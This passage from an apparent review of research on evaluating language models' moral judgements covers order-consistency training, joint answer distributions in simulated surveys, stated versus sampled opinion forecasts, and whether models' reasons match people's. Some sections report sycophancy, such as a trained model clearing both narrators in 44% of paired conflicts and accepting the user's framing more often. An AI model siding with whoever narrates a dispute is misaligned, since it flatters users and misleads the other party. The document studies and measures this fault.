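2. The same model compared every pair of answers for the quality of their arguments. It judged each of the 28 pairs twice, with the answers in both orders.
3. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.
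4. The results gave each answer a strength score, with a penalty if it was longer than the others. Training then made the stronger answers more likely and the weaker ones less likely.

The reward was based on the model's own rating of how well an answer argued its case. It did not test whether the verdict was right, or whether the model would reach a compatible verdict after hearing from the other party.

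The researchers then ran several tests on material not used in training. For the order test, they swapped the two options in the ambiguous scenarios from the survey by Scherrer and colleagues. They took the paired conflicts from ELEPHANT and tested accuracy by asking for the morals of fables. The last column gives results for the untrained model when its prompt included four worked examples chosen to discourage the fault being tested.

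| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Indirect replies | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Pairs with both narrators cleared | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Correct morals for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

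Training made the model much more decisive and less dependent on the order of the options, but the model still cleared both narrators in 44% of pairs, and its accuracy on the fables fell slightly.

The figures for indirectness and framing come from the model's judgements of its own replies, so their levels are unreliable. When a larger Gemma model judged the same replies, it found accepted framing in 54.3% of those from before training, while the smaller model found it in 5.2%. Both models' judgements showed that indirectness fell and acceptance of framing rose. The other three measures do not rely on a judge.

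### Why one kind of consistency did not bring the other

The order test swaps the answer options, while the paired test changes who narrates the conflict. Because the order test keeps the same story and narrator, a model can pass it with any firm preference about the story, including a rule that the narrator is always right. A model with that rule would give the same verdict in either order, but it would also clear both narrators in every pair. Making a model's verdicts firmer can therefore strengthen its bias towards the narrator.

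De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues offer a similar explanation. A model rewarded for giving verdicts with arguments learns to reach a verdict, and the easiest premises to use are those already in the prompt. This did no harm during training, because each dilemma came with a single account and no reason to doubt it. In a real conflict, that account comes from an interested party. The researchers haven't tested whether models accept a prompt's framing more as they become more decisive during training, so this remains a hypothesis.

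The results with worked examples partly support this. With four examples chosen at random, the share of the untrained model's verdicts that changed with the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 4.3%. But the model cleared both narrators in 48.8% of pairs, slightly more than before. Only examples aimed at sycophancy lowered that rate, to 26.8%, which is still about what tossing a coin for each narrator would produce. Compatible verdicts therefore seem to need their own training signal. The targeted examples also made the model more decisive, which is evidence against a simple trade-off between firmness and independence.

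These findings come from one small model and one run of each training method. Two variants of the training kept nearly all of the improvement on the order test. One used synthetic dilemmas, and the other also trained the model's private reasoning. Both variants cleared the two narrators about four percentage points more often than the main version did.

After training, the model was less than half as likely as before to change its moral verdicts when the options swapped places, but this consistency did not carry over to comparing arguments. The model had also acted as the judge in its own tournament, so the researchers tested how reliably it compared pairs of arguments written by people. Its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% after.

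## Matching each question while missing how the answers fit together

Suppose a survey has two questions about whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end their life, one about a patient with cancer and the other about a patient with motor neurone disease. Half of people answer "acceptable" to both, and the other half answer "not acceptable" to both.

A model that draws each answer independently, with 50/50 odds, matches the human split on each question exactly. But it also gives the two patients opposite verdicts half the time, which no person does. To detect this, an evaluator has to look at the joint distribution, meaning how often respondents give each combination of verdicts across several questions.

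| Verdicts | People | Independent draws | Always opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for both patients | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Acceptable for the cancer patient only | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Acceptable for the other patient only | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Acceptable for neither | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The total variation distance from people's joint distribution is 0.5 for independent draws and 1, the maximum, for the model in the last column. Both models get perfect scores when each question is scored separately, for the same reason as the five models of the seat question. The problem grows with the number of questions. On ten questions like these, each person would give the same verdict on all ten, but independent draws would do so only once in 512 attempts on average.

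*Beyond Averages* and most of the other survey comparisons so far looked at one question at a time. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audits simulated respondents on a 68-item questionnaire. Of its baselines, a sampler that draws each answer independently, in proportion to how many people gave it, matches the distributions of human answers best and the correlations between them worst.

### Correlations across population groups

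Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested both kinds of match on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, answer like each of ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East.

They used persona prompting, in which they told the model to answer as a member of the group, and fine-tuning, for which they used ten existing variants of the model, each trained on posts from a Reddit forum for one group, such as r/AskAGerman. With the original, unsteered model, this made 21 models. Each answered every question 500 times at a temperature of 0.9, with the answer options in reverse order half the time.

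To compare the correlations, the researchers left out 18 questions whose answers have no natural order and then took these steps:

1. For each question, they calculated the average answer of each group on a scale from 0 to 1, which gave ten averages per question.
2. For each pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of ten averages. It is close to 1 if the groups that score high on one question also score high on the other.
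3. They did the same with the models' answers, and compared the two lists of correlations.

They compared the lists in two ways. The correlation between the lists measures whether the same pairs of questions go together (the "pattern" columns below, where 1 is perfect). The root mean square error measures how much the correlations differ in size (the "error" columns, where 0 is perfect). They also repeated the analysis after combining the questions into 12 topics.

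| Source of answers | Average distance on single questions | Pattern, questions | Error, questions | Pattern, topics | Error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned variants | 0.198 | 0.09 | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| Persona prompts | 0.219 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Human averages, shuffled among groups | Not applicable | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | Not applicable | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

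Fine-tuning matched people more closely on single questions, but persona prompting reproduced the pattern of correlations slightly better. Neither came close to the human data. Results were mixed for the size of the correlations, with fine-tuning doing better for questions and persona prompting for topics.

The shuffled row also lets us estimate the error of a model with no correlations. Shuffling ten averages at random produces correlations with a variance of 1/9, so the human correlations must have a typical size of about √(0.85² − 1/9) = 0.78. A model with no correlations would therefore have an error of about 0.78 on the questions, and the two methods did only modestly better.

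The fine-tuned variants may have matched people better on single questions partly because their answers varied more, the same entropy effect seen on other opinion surveys. Raising their temperature from 0.6 to 1 reduced their distance from people's answers from 0.223 to 0.192, a larger change than the gap between the two methods.

### What group averages leave untested

These correlations are between groups, so they don't show whether any one respondent's answers fit together. Suppose acceptance of assisted dying ranges from 20% in one group to 80% in another, but each group accepts it equally for both patients. The group averages then have a correlation of 1. An independent sampler that used each group's percentages would reproduce both the averages and the correlation exactly. In a group that splits evenly, it would still give the two patients opposite verdicts half the time.

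Williams and colleagues asked every question in a separate prompt, so no answer to one question was linked to any particular answer to another. This meant they could not have tested individual respondents. They suggest generating whole respondents instead, with each answer depending on the earlier ones.

### Combining accurate shares with linked answers

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, took up this approach. They found that a model trained to answer a questionnaire in sequence usually matched each question less well than a model trained on single questions. They therefore trained two models and combined them:

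1. The first model learns from single questions. Given a person's background, it estimates the probability of each answer.
2. The second model learns from complete questionnaires. It sees a respondent's earlier answers before it predicts the next one, with the questions in random order.
3. The second model writes 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated person. A procedure called constrained projection then gives each questionnaire a weight, so that the overall share of each answer matches the first model's estimate.

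The projection replaces the second model's joint distribution, P, with the closest joint distribution, Q, that has the required shares, where "closest" means the smallest KL(Q‖P). It doesn't edit individual answers.

In the assisted dying example, suppose the second model accepts both patients in 50% of its questionnaires, rejects both in 30%, and gives each of the two opposed pairs of answers in 10%. It then accepts each patient 60% of the time, but the first model's estimate is 50%. After projection, about 40% of questionnaires accept both, 40% reject both and 21% are opposed (the figures are rounded). The acceptance rate for each patient now matches the first model's estimate, and the link between the answers is as strong as before, with an odds ratio of 15. The odds ratio is the product of the two matching shares divided by the product of the two opposed shares, and it equals 1 when the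 answers are independent.

The researchers tested the method on a scale of human values from the European Social Survey and on a survey of teachers' confidence in their abilities. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on values its training questions did not cover. The first two columns are Jensen–Shannon divergences, and the third is the error in Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly answers to a set of related questions correlate. In the assisted dying example, alpha is 1 for people and 0 for independent draws.

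| Method | Single questions | Sets of related answers | Error in alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on surveys | 0.075 | 0.124 | 0.507 |
| Trained on single questions | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.363 |
| Trained to answer in sequence | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.084 |
| Both models with projection | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.078 |
| Two samples of people | 0.007 | Under 0.001 | 0.007 |

The first two columns are not comparable. A divergence between complete sets of answers can't be smaller than the divergence on any one question in the set, so the researchers must have grouped or weighted the data differently for each column.

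Within each column, the combined method did at least as well as the others. It had the lowest error on related answers and on alpha in all 12 comparisons, which covered two surveys, two base models and three kinds of test. Its results still differed clearly from the human samples, and Huang and colleagues trained each model only once.

### Checking combinations against individual records

Alpha summarises many answers at once. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) instead checks particular combinations of answers against records that link each person's answers. It tests Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option, on 20 two-option questions from Pew's American Trends Panel.

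In one test, the researchers supplied the share of people with investments. The model then predicted whether someone had credit-card debt, and used its own answer to predict whether they also had a car loan. It put the share with both debts at 16.1%, but the true figure was 28.0%.

Even if the model had matched the share of people with each type of debt, it could still have been wrong about how many had both. In the survey, 52.1% had credit-card debt and 40.6% had a car loan. With those shares, the proportion with both could be anywhere from 0 to 40.6%, and it would be 21.1% if the debts were independent. The model underestimated both shares and also the association between the debts, with an odds ratio of 1.69 instead of 3.28.

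The model overstated other links between answers. Among men who said traditional values described them well, 56% thought men and women were basically similar in what they are good at in the workplace, but the model predicted 16%. For men who said traditional values did not describe them well, its prediction of 81% was close to the actual 78%.

Wu and Xiao also reversed the order in which the model completed the answers. If its probabilities described one consistent population, the order would make no difference. But the distributions from the two orders differed by 8.8% in total variation for the debts, and by 11.9% for three questions about race. So whatever the true distribution for race is, at least one of the model's two must be about 6% or more away from it.

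An evaluator can run this check without any human data, but passing it doesn't show that the model is accurate. When the model predicted the last two race answers separately, the order couldn't make a difference, yet the result was still 23.1% away from the survey. The researchers chose their cases partly based on earlier results, so these figures don't show how common such errors are.

### Answers that correlate too strongly

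Simulated people's views often fit together more neatly than real people's. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three language models the demographic and political profiles of real respondents to three US surveys. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the respondents' answers. Party allegiance explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the respondents'. The newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, exaggerated the correlations most.

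Adding randomness weakens these correlations. If random variation affects each answer separately, then

observed correlation = correlation between stable views × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the retest correlations of the two questions. Suppose a model's stable views have a correlation of 0.6, but people's answers have one of 0.3. Enough noise to lower both retest correlations to 0.5 would produce a perfect match, so a correlation test can reward random answers too.

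Bang and colleagues could measure this because one survey asked people the same 14 questions twice, ten days apart. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B on that survey. The researchers first adjusted every simulation to match the answer shares within each party, so the rows differ mainly in how answers fit together and how stable they are. The last two columns are scaled so that the value for people is 1.

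| Simulated people | Error in correlations | Retest correlation | Correlation between unrelated issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Profile, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Profile, made more consistent | 2.54 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| Stable personal differences | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Another sample of people | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Raising the temperature looks best on correlation error alone, although its lead over the fourth row is within sampling error. But the people it simulated were only about a third as stable as real people. When the researchers made the profile-only people more consistent, the excess correlation returned.

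The fourth row shows the researchers' own method. They gave each simulated person a level of political engagement, a set of value priorities, and specific issues on which that person disagreed with their party's usual view. They drew these traits at random but kept them fixed for each person. They also sharpened the answer probabilities so that each person would mostly repeat the same answer. The simulated people switched sides on 7.4% of questions when asked again, compared with 8.1% for real people and 14.9% to 18.1% for the methods that left more randomness in.

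When Bang and colleagues compared methods at the same level of stability, their own method had the lowest correlation error for both open models on all three surveys. It did not always help with GPT-6.1 Sol, for which a simpler method did better after the adjustment for party (1.91 against 2.22).

Even a model that matches the average strength of the correlations between people's answers can miss their pattern. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up to the questionnaire audit, the median correlation between items was 0.36 for ordinary language models and 0.22 for people. Models that return answer probabilities, like Jev, came closer, at 0.28. But their answers mostly rose and fell together, while people's answers clustered by the trait each set of questions measured.

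On some moral questions, there may be no correlation to measure because the simulated answers never vary. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated samples with the World Values Survey. On each of seven questions about ethical norms, every simulated person gave the same answer.

### From a simulated public to one adviser

An assistant that gives advice is a single respondent, so only some of these tests apply to it, including the check for opposed verdicts. If a nurse asks about both dying patients, the assistant should not say that helping one is acceptable and helping the other is not, unless it can point to a relevant difference.

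Repeating or rewording each question may not reveal this fault. The stored coin from the advice benchmark is flipped once for each question, and the result stays the same however the question is worded. It would pass both checks and still give the two patients opposite verdicts half the time. To detect the fault, the evaluator has to ask the related questions together and count the pairs that get opposite verdicts.

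They should do this both within one conversation and across separate ones. When separate conversations share no memory, the model's answers are independent. If it answers "acceptable" with probability p for one patient and q for the other, the chance of opposite verdicts is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). When p and q are equal, this is also the chance that the model gives different answers when asked the same question twice. A model's verdicts on such pairs can therefore match consistently across conversations only if its verdict on each case is stable.

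Within one conversation, the model's second answer can depend on its first. It might draw "acceptable" or "not acceptable" at random for the first patient and then repeat that verdict for the second. The joint distribution of its answers would match people's perfectly, but a second nurse who asked the same questions could get the opposite advice on both patients. The joint test therefore needs a retest in a new conversation.

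Errors in predicting one view from another also matter if an assistant tailors its moral advice to a user's values. An assistant that relied on Jev's prediction for men with traditional values would assume that such a user thinks men and women have different strengths at work, when most of those men said the opposite. The assistant could avoid this mistake by asking the user what he thinks.

Matching how strongly people's answers to different questions correlate is a poor goal for an AI adviser. These correlations depend on differences between respondents, so an adviser that gives everyone the same verdicts will show none, however well its views fit together. If its verdicts do vary, a strong correlation may only mean that it applies one principle to similar cases. Some of the correlations in people's answers also come from party loyalty. People's views on climate policy may help predict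 their views on veterans' care, but that gives an adviser no reason to link the two.

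## Predicting people's verdicts without sharing their reasons

An evaluator could still doubt the moral judgement of a model that has passed every test so far. Such a model correctly predicts that 60 people in 100 find reclining an airline seat acceptable, always gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question, and answers related questions consistently. But a model can predict what people think without judging who is right, and it can reach the same verdicts as people for reasons they would reject.

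### Asking for the split instead of sampling it

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly asked a model to estimate how much people's verdicts vary, instead of sampling many answers from it or inventing many personas.

The human answers came in two sets. In the first, 727 Americans rated 144 short moral scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The second came from an international survey of about 45,000 people in 32 countries, with 36 main questions about family and gender roles.

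As a baseline, each model answered every question 500 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers then asked each model what percentage of people would choose each answer. Separately, they asked it for the mean and standard deviation of people's answers, which they turned into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. They also averaged these two predicted distributions. The table shows the total variation distance between each method's distribution and people's answers.

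| Method | GPT-5, moral scenarios | Average of four models, moral scenarios | GPT-4.1, family questions | Llama 3.3 70B, family questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 sampled answers | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Stated percentages | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Stated mean and standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Average of the two distributions | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Stated estimates were much closer to people's answers than sampled answers were. The best format depended on the model. Qwen3-32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, but it could usually state a mean and standard deviation. When Llama was prompted to answer as individual survey participants, using their real demographic details, its distance from people's answers was 0.37, which fell between the distances for sampling and for stated estimates.

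The researchers don't give a score for uniform answers, spread evenly over the nine possible ratings, but we can estimate one. People's ratings of a scenario had an average standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If their ratings follow a bell curve, the uniform distribution would be at least 0.4 away from theirs. GPT-5's stated percentages therefore contain information about people, but its sampled answers probably match people's ratings less well than uniform answers would.

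For the moral scenarios, the researchers changed the task as well as the method. They asked for the model's own rating when sampling, but asked it to forecast people's ratings in the other prompts. A model with a firm view of its own would do badly at the first task however well it could predict people's ratings. The family questions allow a fairer comparison because the researchers told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant when sampling. Stated percentages had an even larger advantage on those questions.

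Meister and colleagues had already found that stated percentages beat 30 written answers, both on opinion surveys and on ratings of how much people wanted to read particular books. They called the difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap:

gap = (distance for written answers ÷ distance for stated percentages) − 1

The increase in distance ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Anthropic's Opus, which went from 0.226 to 0.325 when it had to produce answers instead of percentages. Uniform answers had a distance of 0.363, so Opus lost most of its advantage over them. Sampling error in the 30 answers accounts for part of the increase.

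### Forecasting opinion and judging the case

Stated percentages could be the same on every call, but Dillion and colleagues asked for each estimate only once, at a temperature of 0, so they did not measure how stable the estimates are in ordinary use.

Even a perfectly stable estimate only predicts what people think. A model that reports the 60/40 split on the airline seat could then call reclining acceptable, call it unacceptable or give no verdict, and its distribution-matching score would be the same. Similarly, a pollster who opposes assisted dying can accurately predict how many people support it.

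The forecasts also describe groups much better than individuals. When Llama simulated individual participants, its answers correlated only 0.28 with those people's actual answers. Dillion and colleagues warn against treating an accurate group distribution as a prediction of what any one person thinks. They add that their results may not extend to advice, explanations or decisions.

GPT-5's confidence in its own ratings followed a similar pattern. It was lower on scenarios where people disagreed more (a correlation of −0.44 with the standard deviation of their ratings), but it had almost no relation to how far GPT-5's rating was from people's average (−0.02).

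### The same verdict for different reasons

A model may reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 short items from ETHICS, an older benchmark of moral judgements, using 100 from each of its five parts: commonsense morality, deontology (here, whether an excuse releases someone from a duty), justice, utilitarianism and virtue.

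Three people from a pool of five annotators with a broadly Central European background judged each item. Seven models judged the same items. Three were leading commercial models when tested (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), and four were smaller open models from the Gemma and GaMS families.

People and models also chose reasons from fixed lists, which varied by topic:

- For an act they judged wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice and respect.
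- For an excuse, they chose whether it was impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. If they saw a moral issue, they could also choose from the ten principles.
- For an expectation about fair treatment, they chose a reason such as "deserved" or "not deserved".

The utilitarianism and virtue items had only free-text reasons, which the researchers left out of this comparison.

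The three commercial models gave the annotators' majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items, but their reasons matched the annotators' reasons less well. The table shows agreement between pairs of respondents. In the two rows on principles, agreement is the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. In the other rows, it is how often both picked the same option.

| Reasons | Two annotators | Two commercial models | An annotator and a model |
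|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The annotators often disagreed with each other about reasons too, so the models did better than the low figures in the last column suggest. In each row, agreement between a person and a model was 83% to 89% of the agreement between two people. The commercial models agreed with each other more than people did, so a user who consulted several of them would get a narrower range of reasons than someone who asked several people.

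The models' reasons also differed from people's. For excuses, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0% for the commercial models and 55.8% for the open ones). On the commonsense items, the commercial models cited respect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%) and cited promise-keeping and truthfulness less often.

In one item, a driver is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators called it irrelevant, presumably because stealing a car doesn't exempt the driver from the toll, while all the models called it morally wrong.

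Both descriptions fit this excuse, but respondents could choose only one, so some of the gap may come from how they read the instructions. The different reasons would matter if they led to different verdicts in other cases. The table compares two simple rules on the original excuse and two invented ones.

| Driver's excuse | Reject irrelevant excuses | Reject excuses that mention wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
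| "I stole this car." | Reject | Reject |
| "I paid yesterday." | Reject | Accept |
| "I stole this car, and it has an electronic toll pass." | Accept | Reject |

The last excuse is a good answer to the question about cash, although the driver is still a thief. A benchmark made up of cases like the first could not distinguish the two rules, however many items it had. Machidon and colleagues did not test such variations, so their results don't show that the models follow the second rule.

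Some differences in reasons may reflect different verdicts. On the justice items, someone who thinks an expectation is unreasonable will naturally choose "not deserved". The commercial models chose that reason more often than people did (46.0% against 37.3%), and they disagreed with the majority verdict on 12% to 18% of these items. Comparing reasons only where the verdicts matched would remove this effect.

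Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons a model gives may not have caused its verdict. The same is true of people, but the user can at least challenge a stated reason.

### Why popularity is a poor measure of justification

If Ben asks why the passenger in front may recline into his knees, one answer is that that passenger's ticket includes a reclining seat. Ben can dispute this reason by pointing out that his own ticket includes legroom. Telling him that 60 people in 100 think reclining is acceptable doesn't answer his question.

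The popular answer may also rest on prejudice or false information. Suppose 60% of a town's residents think a landlord may refuse tenants of a particular religion, because they wrongly believe its members damage property. A model that matches the town's opinion will approve of the refusal 60% of the time. A model that accurately reports the split won't endorse the refusal, but the landlord won't learn from it that the belief is false.

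Wagner and Abend distinguish what people say, what they believe and what the evidence supports. What people write can be a biased sample of what they believe. They cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, probably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A well-designed survey can correct for this bias, but not for mistaken beliefs. In their example, a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a 10% probability to the Earth being flat just because 10% of people believe it.

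The share of people who hold a view can also understate how much confidence it deserves. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, although the vote will usually be close to 60/40. If each person's chance is only 40%, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. And if everyone has copied the same source, 101 opinions provide no more evidence than one. A 60/40 split could justify different levels of confidence, depending on how people formed their views. In the landlord's town, the residents share a prejudice, so their errors are far from independent.

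Wagner and Abend criticise Meister and colleagues for assuming that a model's outputs should match human variation. The criticism seems unfair when the aim is to simulate a group, since a simulated survey should include the group's mistakes. It is stronger when someone judges a model's advice by how closely its outputs match that variation.

### The case for staying close to public opinion

The flat-Earth question is easier to settle than most moral disputes because scientists agree on how to test it. Two passengers can agree on every fact about a reclining seat and still disagree about who should give way. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) point out that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions, and that often no single answer is correct. Without an agreed standard, it's hard to say how confident a model should be, or whether a population's balance of opinion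 is wrong.

A developer also needs to justify departing from public opinion. If it decides that the public is wrong, it presents its own moral view to millions of users who had no say in it. Outsiders can measure public opinion and check a model against it, which gives them some protection against a company that wants to promote its own values.

This is a good argument for making developers explain such departures, but a weaker argument for copying the public's split. If contested questions have no agreed standard, the public's split isn't an agreed standard for them. Some moral disagreements also rest on factual errors, as in the landlord's case, and an evaluator can identify those without deciding which moral theory is right.

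People's answers may also vary because they misunderstood the question. Dillion and colleagues tested scenarios that another research team had reworded, including "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People found the reworded scenarios more confusing than the originals, and their moral ratings varied more, with an average standard deviation of 1.66 points instead of 1.30. A model that matched this extra variation would reproduce confusion as well as moral disagreement.

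### Testing moral competence

Several researchers want evaluators to look beyond verdicts. In the *Nature* paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence is important for predicting how a model will behave in future. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives organ transplant allocation as a decision where competence would matter.

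Haas and colleagues also argue that competence is hard to test because moral decisions depend on many considerations that change with the context, and because a model's users around the world have many moral outlooks. They propose adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. In the toll booth case, an adversarial test might use the thief with the electronic pass to check whether a model rejects any excuse involving a crime. A confirmatory test might check that the model accepts other excuses that do remove the duty to pay cash.

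*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) instead defines competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which doesn't explicitly require acting for the right reasons.

Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. The table shows how many included each feature.

| Feature of the evaluation | Papers |
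|---|---|
| Verdicts | 68 |
| Comparison of verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Justifications for verdicts | 33 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Weighing of morally relevant facts | 23 |
| Ability to adopt different moral outlooks | 13 |
| Whether verdicts are reasonable | 10 |
| Recognising when more information is needed | 3 |

They propose that evaluators make three changes. The first is to give models raw information instead of short scenarios that already highlight what matters morally. The second is to assess the quality of a model's reasoning and its ability to work within different moral frameworks, rather than the accuracy of its verdicts. The third is to check whether answers are reasonable and consistent instead of comparing them with a single correct answer. Some newer benchmarks already assess reasoning, including *MoReBench* (Handoko,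 Siegel and Lee, 2026), which also covers whether models can reason from several moral perspectives.

An evaluator who checked only whether a verdict was reasonable would accept either verdict on the airline seat but only one on the landlord. This suits contested questions better than a majority label, but someone still has to decide which verdicts are reasonable, and the people who decide may share a prejudice. A model that picks its verdict at random on each call would also pass on the airline seat, so the evaluator would still need to repeat the question to see whether the verdict changes.

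A model can score well on written reasons by writing a good argument for a verdict it picked at random. Evaluators can check for this by changing the fact that the model cites. If it cites the ticket as including the right to recline, they can add that the airline bans reclining during meals and that dinner has just arrived. If the verdict depends on the cited reason, "acceptable" should become much less common, by more than the usual variation between repeated runs. A model that picks its verdict at random on each call would still give "acceptable" 60% of the time, whatever reason it had given.

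Dillion and colleagues made similar changes to half of their scenarios, altering how much someone helped or harmed another person, how vulnerable that person was, or whether the act was intentional. GPT-5's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95 on the new versions and 0.98 on the originals. This is good evidence that the model responds to some morally relevant facts much as people do. The researchers did not ask it to explain its ratings, so they could not check whether the facts it would have cited were the ones that changed its ratings.
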